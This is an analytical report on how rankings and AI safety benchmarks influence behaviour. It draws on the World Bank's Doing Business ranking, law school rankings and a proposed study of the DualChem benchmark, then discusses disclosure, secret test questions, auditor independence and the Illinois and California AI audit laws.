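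The original test has become difficult to repeat. Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), no longer distributes the photographs, because European privacy law now protects many of them. AJL's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* announced the release of the products' original answers instead. Researchers can reanalyse those answers but can't use them to test a new product.

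### The World Bank's ranking of countries

Researchers have studied the effects of the World Bank's *Doing Business* much more thoroughly than those of any AI benchmark. The Bank published data on business regulation for several years before it ranked all the countries in 2006. It chose a single ranking partly because politicians and journalists would understand it easily. Its staff compared the ranking to sport, where keeping score makes everyone want to win.

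Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, compared what governments in 134 countries required of people starting a company before and after 2006, adjusting for factors such as national income, World Bank loans and the previous year's requirements. Since many countries were already reducing these requirements, they repeated the analysis with an allowance for a steady yearly trend.

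| Requirement | Change from 2006 | Change after allowing for the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | −10% | 0% |
| Cost | −11% | −5% |
| Number of procedures | −3.5% | −2% |
| Number of days | −8% | −3% |

The trend accounts for more than half of the apparent effect on cost and all of the effect on minimum capital. The remaining reductions in cost and procedures narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the reduction in days could easily be due to chance. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest. But these figures are for a single year, and the effects accumulate in the model. In the long run, a country that required ten procedures would require about one fewer.

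All the countries in the study were first ranked in the same year, so there was no unranked group for comparison. If something else encouraged governments to cut regulation in 2006, the estimated effect of the ranking would include that influence too. The estimate could also be too low, because the Bank had already published a list of the top 20 countries in 2005, and some governments may have begun cutting regulation in anticipation of the full ranking.

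Some governments set up committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. These countries made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places between 2007 and 2014 while the others fell 13. Governments that want to reform are more likely to form a committee, so the committees may not have caused these differences. Doshi and colleagues also did not know exactly when the committees were formed, so some of the reforms may have come first. The gain per reform is more revealing. Each reform raised a country with a committee about 1.03 places but a country without one only 0.55, which suggests that the committees chose reforms partly for their effect on the ranking.

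Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals to find out whether investors paid attention to the ranking itself. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income in an unnamed country. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, the group that saw the rank of 30 was 1.1 points more willing to recommend an investment than the group that saw 130. But it was hardly more willing than the group that saw no rank, so almost all of the difference came from the bad rank making people less willing to recommend investing.

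Random assignment makes selection an unlikely explanation for this result. But real investors have far more information than the participants did, and they have their own money at stake. The experiment shows that a poor rank can put investors off, which gives governments a reason to care about their rank, but it can't show how much investment any country lost.

In 2020 the World Bank suspended its Doing Business ranking after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. A law firm hired by the Bank then reported that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders, and the Bank abandoned the report in September 2021. People evidently thought the ranking important enough to manipulate, which is some evidence of its influence.

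The scandal also shows a weakness in using a ranking's own data to measure its effects. The irregular figures came after most of the years that Doshi and colleagues studied, but the requirements they analysed were the World Bank's own indicators. If a government changes a law and officials ignore the change, the indicator improves even though nothing changes for businesses. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison with surveys of firms, which found that the Bank's measures of formal rules bore little relation to how long things took in practice. Studies of an AI benchmark's effects should likewise use measures other than the benchmark's own scores.

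### How law schools responded to rankings

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied reactivity among American law schools in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranked the schools every year, partly on students' test scores and graduates' employment. Some schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high scores. Others put weaker applicants into part-time programmes, where their scores did not count towards the ranking at the time, or gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates.

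Espeland and Sauder describe two mechanisms by which rankings change behavior. In a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a ranking helps create the differences it measures. For example, a school that drops a few places may attract weaker applicants, which lowers its score the following year. *Commensuration* means converting different qualities into quantities on a common scale. Once a single number combines teaching, reputation and employment, people compare schools by small differences in that number and pay less attention to what it leaves out.

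Their evidence came largely from interviews, which are good for discovering how people respond to a measure. Few researchers would have thought to look for the temporary jobs if nobody had mentioned them. Interviews are less useful for showing how much a ranking changed legal education as a whole, because nearly every law school was ranked and other pressures, such as rising tuition fees, affected the schools at the same time.

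### AI standards and company investment

Canayaz and Wang (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, tried to estimate the effect of international AI standards on company spending. Companies that already invest heavily in AI may also push for more standards, so a simple comparison would not isolate this effect. They therefore looked for what economists call an *instrument*, an event that changes the number of standards but has no other connection to company spending.

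Canayaz and Wang used the rotation of temporary members on the United Nations Security Council to predict the number of AI standards, then compared the prediction with companies' spending. Earlier research had found that countries receive more aid while they hold a temporary seat, possibly in exchange for support. Canayaz and Wang argue that these countries also become more or less sympathetic to the permanent members on standards committees, so the number of AI standards from committees led by the United States, for example, changes as countries join and leave the Council.

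They express the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies. When the number of standards from US-led committees rose by one standard deviation, research and development (R&D) spending by the average American firm rose by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with firms in other countries that lead committees. If the standard deviation of R&D spending were $50 million, that would be an extra $12 million. The type of standard made a large difference:

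- Standards for machine learning increased capital spending by 0.22 standard deviations.
- Standards for exchanging data increased R&D by 0.12.
- Privacy standards reduced R&D by 0.61.

If these estimates are right, a committee's choice of subject affects what companies spend money on, which would be a political effect. The method assumes that Security Council membership affects firms only through standards, which is doubtful. A permanent member that wants a country's vote might offer it a trade deal or buy more of its exports, and either could change company spending directly. Countries also campaign for their seats, so membership is not random. Even a reliable estimate would apply only to standards that depend on this sort of diplomacy, and most safety benchmarks do not come from international committees.

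The privacy result, a fall in R&D spending, does not show whether the public lost more than it gained. Less R&D hurts companies and perhaps their customers, but some of the abandoned projects might have misused people's data.

### Following a single decision

Statistical methods work best with many companies or countries. To explain one decision, researchers can use *process tracing*, which means reconstructing the steps that led to it and asking how well each piece of evidence fits the competing explanations. Bayes' rule gives this reasoning a precise form:

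odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the test had influence) / P(evidence if it had none)

Suppose we start with even odds that a benchmark led a developer to retrain its model, and then find an internal memo that gives the benchmark as the reason. If the chance of finding such a memo is 40% when the benchmark mattered and 2% when it did not, the odds rise to 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. If we look and find no memo, the probability falls only to about 38%, because companies often don't record their reasons. Dates can be stronger evidence against a claim. If the developer had finished retraining before anyone there knew about the benchmark, the benchmark did not cause the retraining.

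Doshi and colleagues used process tracing to study India, which was 130th in the World Bank's ranking when Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a target of 50th, later raised to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, a government department published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly. Officials also lobbied the Bank for better scores and created a similar ranking of Indian states. The proposals would be unlikely to match the indicators so closely if the government had ignored the ranking when choosing reforms. But Doshi and colleagues think Modi would have been a reformer anyway. The evidence is therefore stronger that the ranking influenced *which* reforms India made than that it caused India to reform at all.

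Comparing drafts of a document shows what changed and when, but not why, as with the removal of discrimination from the European code's main list of risks. Researchers can learn more by checking the drafts against the comments the drafters received. If the final text contains an unusual phrase that only one company proposed, that company probably influenced the wording. If 40 organisations asked for the same change, it's much harder to tell whose request mattered.

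Interviews can reveal reasons that nobody wrote down, but people may misremember them or have an interest in a particular story. A benchmark's designer may want credit for making a model safer, while the model's developer may prefer to say that it had already planned the improvement. It helps to interview them separately, ask about a specific decision instead of influence in general, and check their answers against dated documents.

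Counts of participants show who had an opportunity to influence a standard, but not who persuaded whom, as the argument over the membership of JTC 21 made clear. If patients or trade unions took no part, that is a good reason to look for interests that the standard neglects.

### A proposed study of DualChem

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have combined these methods to measure the political effects of an AI safety benchmark. DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, would be a good benchmark to study because its finding about refusals gave developers a specific weakness to fix. Researchers could examine whether DualChem led developers to put more effort into chemical risks and less into other risks.

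| Part of the study | Proposed choice |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The refusal rate for severe questions minus the refusal rate for mild ones |
| Comparison group | Biology questions of similar severity, put to the same models |
| Dates | Several model versions from the year before DualChem's publication and the year after |
| Documents | Developers' test plans, orders for training data and minutes of safety meetings |
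| Result against influence | No extra improvement in chemistry, and no documents linking DualChem to a decision |

The outcome is the difference between two refusal rates, because a model could raise a single rate by refusing every chemistry question. Independent experts should write new questions for the study, so that a developer cannot do well just by learning to recognise DualChem's style. Graders should not know which version of a model produced each answer. Someone also has to save current models' answers soon, since companies often withdraw old versions.

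Biology is a useful comparison because general concern about weapons should affect both subjects. Suppose the difference in refusal rates rises from 3 to 25 points in chemistry and from 4 to 16 points in biology. The estimated effect of DualChem is then 22 − 12 = 10 points. This estimate assumes that the difference would have risen equally in both subjects without DualChem (the parallel trends assumption). If chemistry had already been improving faster than biology before publication, the estimate would be unreliable.

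The number of developers limits how precise the estimate can be. With 12 developers whose individual results have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% margin of error is about 7.6 points. Asking each model thousands of questions would not help much, because the 12 companies would still differ from one another. The researchers should decide in advance what size of effect would matter. If they choose 10 points and find an effect of 2, the upper end of the range is 9.6, so they can reject the claim that DualChem had a large effect specific to chemistry.

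They could not yet rule out every kind of influence. A developer that read about DualChem might have improved its treatment of chemistry and biology together, and the comparison would then show no difference. If the test plans show that the developers had scheduled this work before they heard of DualChem, and neither the papers nor the interviews give any sign that it changed the plans, the claim of influence fails for those developers. If the plans changed soon after publication and refer to DualChem's results, the benchmark probably influenced them even though the comparison showed no difference.

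To tell whether other risks lost attention, researchers would also need to know how many hours each developer's safety staff spent on chemistry, biology, privacy and discrimination before and after the test or standard was published. Public model cards would be a poor substitute, because a company can stop reporting a test and still run it. Developers may refuse to share their records of staff hours, so a regulator or government institute might have to collect them and publish only the totals.

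The government could make a better comparison by planning it before releasing the next benchmarks. If six benchmarks for different fields were ready, officials could publish three chosen by lottery and hold back the other three for a year. The lottery would keep officials from picking the fields where developers were already improving. But it would also delay three tests that might have exposed dangerous models, so it would be easier to justify for less urgent risks than for weapons.

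## What would make the choices behind tests accountable?

Scale AI and its experts chose DualChem's questions and decided which were severe before anyone could study the test's effects. To hold designers accountable for such choices, outsiders need to know about them and have some way to get bad ones changed. Most proposed reforms give outsiders more information, but fewer give them any power over the test.

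### Publishing choices and interests

The easiest reform is for designers to publish how they defined a harm, who labelled the answers, how they weighted the results and which risks they left out. Designers clearly stated their omissions for only about a third of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review. Writing such a statement should take days rather than months, since the designers already know most of what belongs in it.

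McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, turned this kind of disclosure into a scoring system called BenchRisk. They read the public documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead people who rely on it, along with 196 precautions. Each failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and each precaution reduces one or both. For each failure, a benchmark earns

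points = (initial likelihood × initial severity) − (remaining likelihood × remaining severity)

For example, BenchRisk gives a severity of 0.8 to letting developers run a test as often as they like. Limiting the number of runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and earns the benchmark 0.56 points. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium ML Commons, got these points, but WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, did not.

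All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of five areas, such as how well they cover their subject or how long they stay reliable. This is a useful warning to buyers, but the scores are less exact than they look because experts estimated how severe the risks were and how much precautions reduced them. When five of the researchers separately scored the bias benchmark BBQ, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. One BenchRisk author also listed ML Commons as an affiliation on that year's paper by Schwartz and colleagues, which readers would want to know when comparing AILuminate's score with others.

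A good BenchRisk score shows that designers took precautions, but only a separate study could show whether buyers who consult the scores choose safer models. Disclosure also doesn't oblige anyone to change anything. A designer could disclose that its test counts a rude joke and instructions for a poison as one failure each, and keep counting them that way.

Disclosing who paid for a test exposes hidden interests and takes little effort, although some funders may refuse to pay if they can't stay anonymous (Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as FrontierMath's funder). There is some evidence that disclosure can backfire. In an experiment described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. When the guessers knew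 about this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A safety evaluator has a reputation to lose, unlike an adviser in a one-off experiment, but the result is a reason to limit conflicts of interest as well as disclose them.

### Competing tests and expiry dates

With several tests, buyers depend less on one designer's judgement. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the history of thermometers, whose conflicting readings led to better instruments and eventually to a better understanding of temperature.

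The main cost is money. According to Weidinger and colleagues, running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours on specialised processors, even though Anthropic and Microsoft provided their models for free. Researchers could run older language tests on a laptop in a few hours.

More tests also give developers more results to choose from. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent tests by luck. If the developer can publish whichever result it likes, it has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass. A regulator could require models to pass all five, which an unsafe model would almost never do by luck. But then a safe model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. Competing tests therefore help most when someone other than the developer decides in advance which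 results count and how to combine them.

An expiry date forces designers to reconsider a test that has become too easy or that measures the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues describe how the idea of car safety changed over the twentieth century. Governments first concentrated on drivers, with licences and drunk-driving laws, and later on how well a car protects its occupants. European tests eventually also considered pedestrians and cyclists, who may never have bought a car.

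An official estimate is that US vehicle safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. It is unclear from this figure how much revising the tests contributed, because the government was also setting compulsory standards and getting manufacturers to recall defective cars. In a more direct example from medicine, a US database of device failures revealed that some devices worked worse for patients of certain races, and this informed new guidance on whom to include in trials. Reports of harm from AI products could similarly give designers a reason to replace a test before its expiry date.

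Replacing a test makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones, so designers would need to run both versions on the same models for a while. Each replacement would also give companies another chance to lobby for an easier test.

### Secret questions

Secret questions, such as those in FrontierMath and NIST's new evaluation programme, are harder for developers to train on but also harder for outsiders to check. McGregor and colleagues give a benchmark credit for withholding its answers, but they acknowledge that researchers make faster progress with tests they can download.

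| Partial solution | What outsiders learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted reviewers examine the secret questions | The reviewers' opinion of the test | The public has to trust whoever picked the reviewers |
| Designers release old questions after a delay | The full content of past tests | Errors may come to light after a model is on sale |
| Designers publish a specification and keep the questions secret | Subjects, weights and marking rules | Outsiders can't tell whether the questions match the specification |

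Designers can combine these measures. Suppose a test of medical advice has 1,000 secret questions, and the published specification shows that none of them concerns pregnancy. An association of midwives could object to that without seeing the questions. Reviewers could check a random sample of 60 questions against the specification. If 5% of all the questions have wrong reference answers, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. A year later, the designer could release 250 of the questions and write new ones to replace them.

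The designer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file before testing any models. This is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters a word. Once the designer releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the questions haven't changed.

Delayed release does not suit questions about making weapons, since a useful answer will probably still be dangerous in ten years. For those tests, the public has to rely on reviewers cleared to see secret material, so it matters a great deal who appoints them.

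### Who should choose the auditor?

Independent audits address the problem of companies reporting on themselves. Some of the best evidence about them comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors chosen and paid by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher.

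The researchers changed the auditing system for a random group of plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Auditors of AI systems also have a harder job, since they rarely have a physical quantity to measure or a legal limit to compare it with.

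Illinois and California both passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but neither state adopted the Gujarat design.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 for the largest developers | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The company that wants an assessment | Not specified; usually the audited company |
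| Who sets the criteria? | The law lists subjects, and the developer sets its own thresholds | The auditor proposes methods when it applies for state approval | The auditor, using recognised industry standards where they exist |
| Who receives the result? | The public gets a redacted report | The law does not require publication | The audited company |
| Who can challenge it? | The state attorney general can sue the developer | The state can withdraw its approval of the auditor | Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state |

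### Illinois SB 315

Illinois is the first state to require outside safety audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

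The auditor must check and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. Suppose that framework treats a model as dangerous if it scores above 60% on an in-house biology test, and a new model scores 55%. The auditor doesn't have to say whether 60% was a sensible threshold. The developer still makes that value judgement, but the auditor makes it harder for the developer to ignore its own rule.

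The framework also need only cover catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass every audit without testing for discrimination. The Act defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but may first redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. It must explain its redactions as far as it safely can. It may also require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict what they copy. The Act gives the attorney general and the state's emergency agency access to the report "with redactions", so they might see no more than the public does, although another provision seems to imply that they could hold the full version.

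Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, though people harmed by an AI model keep their rights under other laws. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2% of that revenue.

### California SB 813 and AB 1405

*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent and independent. Every year, an approved organization must report its methods and any relevant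 changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature, but it does not have to report the results of its assessments.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given private tests much more legal force. In 2025 the bill provided immunity from lawsuits over harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that lawmakers first replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove, and then removed the presumption too. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in court but does not decide the case, and the injured person can still argue that the standard was too weak.

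Lawmakers also dropped a plan for a state commission to write the standards. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the commission would have set minimum standards based on existing law and more advanced ones based on best practice. The public would have had an identifiable authority to blame for a bad standard, as with the European Commission's power to write its own specifications. Instead, the agency has to consider existing standards and hold working groups to help identify suitable ones.

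According to the text on CalMatters, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or carries out audits of compliance with California law on AI to register from 2029. Auditors must tell the state which standards they use and state in each report what they couldn't examine. They can't audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final law has no waiting period, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to please it.

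The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that the responsible agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. If 50 auditors covered that cost through registration fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000, which could exclude small non-profits. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but the state can charge less.

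At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. A supporter replied that businesses depend on audited financial statements and that registered AI auditors could create similar confidence. The comparison supports making auditors independent better than it answers the objection about standards, since financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that other people wrote. But the lack of agreed rules is a weaker argument against making auditors disclose their methods, because disclosure helps people find out which methods are poor.

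### Paying affected people to take part

None of these laws gives people harmed by AI a guaranteed role in deciding what auditors measure. Schwartz and colleagues describe a process that begins by identifying the groups a system is most likely to harm. Those groups can then help evaluators define the problem, set goals and consider what would happen without the evaluation. Paying 30 people $200 a day for five days would cost $30,000, less than the fees for running HELM in 2022, although staff and translators would cost extra.

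Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023) used a survey of LGBTQ+ people to build *WinoQueer*, a benchmark of bias against them. They turned the stereotypes respondents reported into pairs of sentences, one about an LGBTQ+ person and one about somebody else, and checked which sentence a model treated as more probable. The models they tested generally showed considerable bias. Further training reduced it somewhat, and training on social media posts by members of the community worked better than training on news articles about them.

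The respondents' answers determined which stereotypes WinoQueer covered, but the researchers chose the subject and the method of comparing sentences, which resembles the one in CrowS-Pairs. A transgender patient who worried more about bad medical advice than about stereotypes could not have turned the benchmark into a test of medical advice. To influence the subject or method, people would have to take part before the researchers chose them.

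Consulting the public could delay urgent work. An institute with two weeks to test a model for biological risks can't spend them recruiting a panel. But it could run a provisional test immediately and give it an expiry date of, say, six months, while a panel considers how much uncertainty the public should accept. The panel would not need to see any dangerous questions. Delays also have other causes. In Europe's JTC 21, the dispute over an international standard that large companies wanted to use took more than a year.

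Unpaid participation favours organised interests, because companies can send employees while most patients have to take time off work. SB 813 also favours organised interests, because its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the agency only has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate".

Payment and random selection would help, but a random panel can miss small groups. If 1% of the population uses a wheelchair, a panel of 50 has about a 60% chance of including no wheelchair users. Organisers can reserve places for the people most likely to be harmed, but then they have to decide who those people are, and they may overlook a group. They should publish the list of groups with reserved places before choosing the panel, and let groups missing from it apply for a place.
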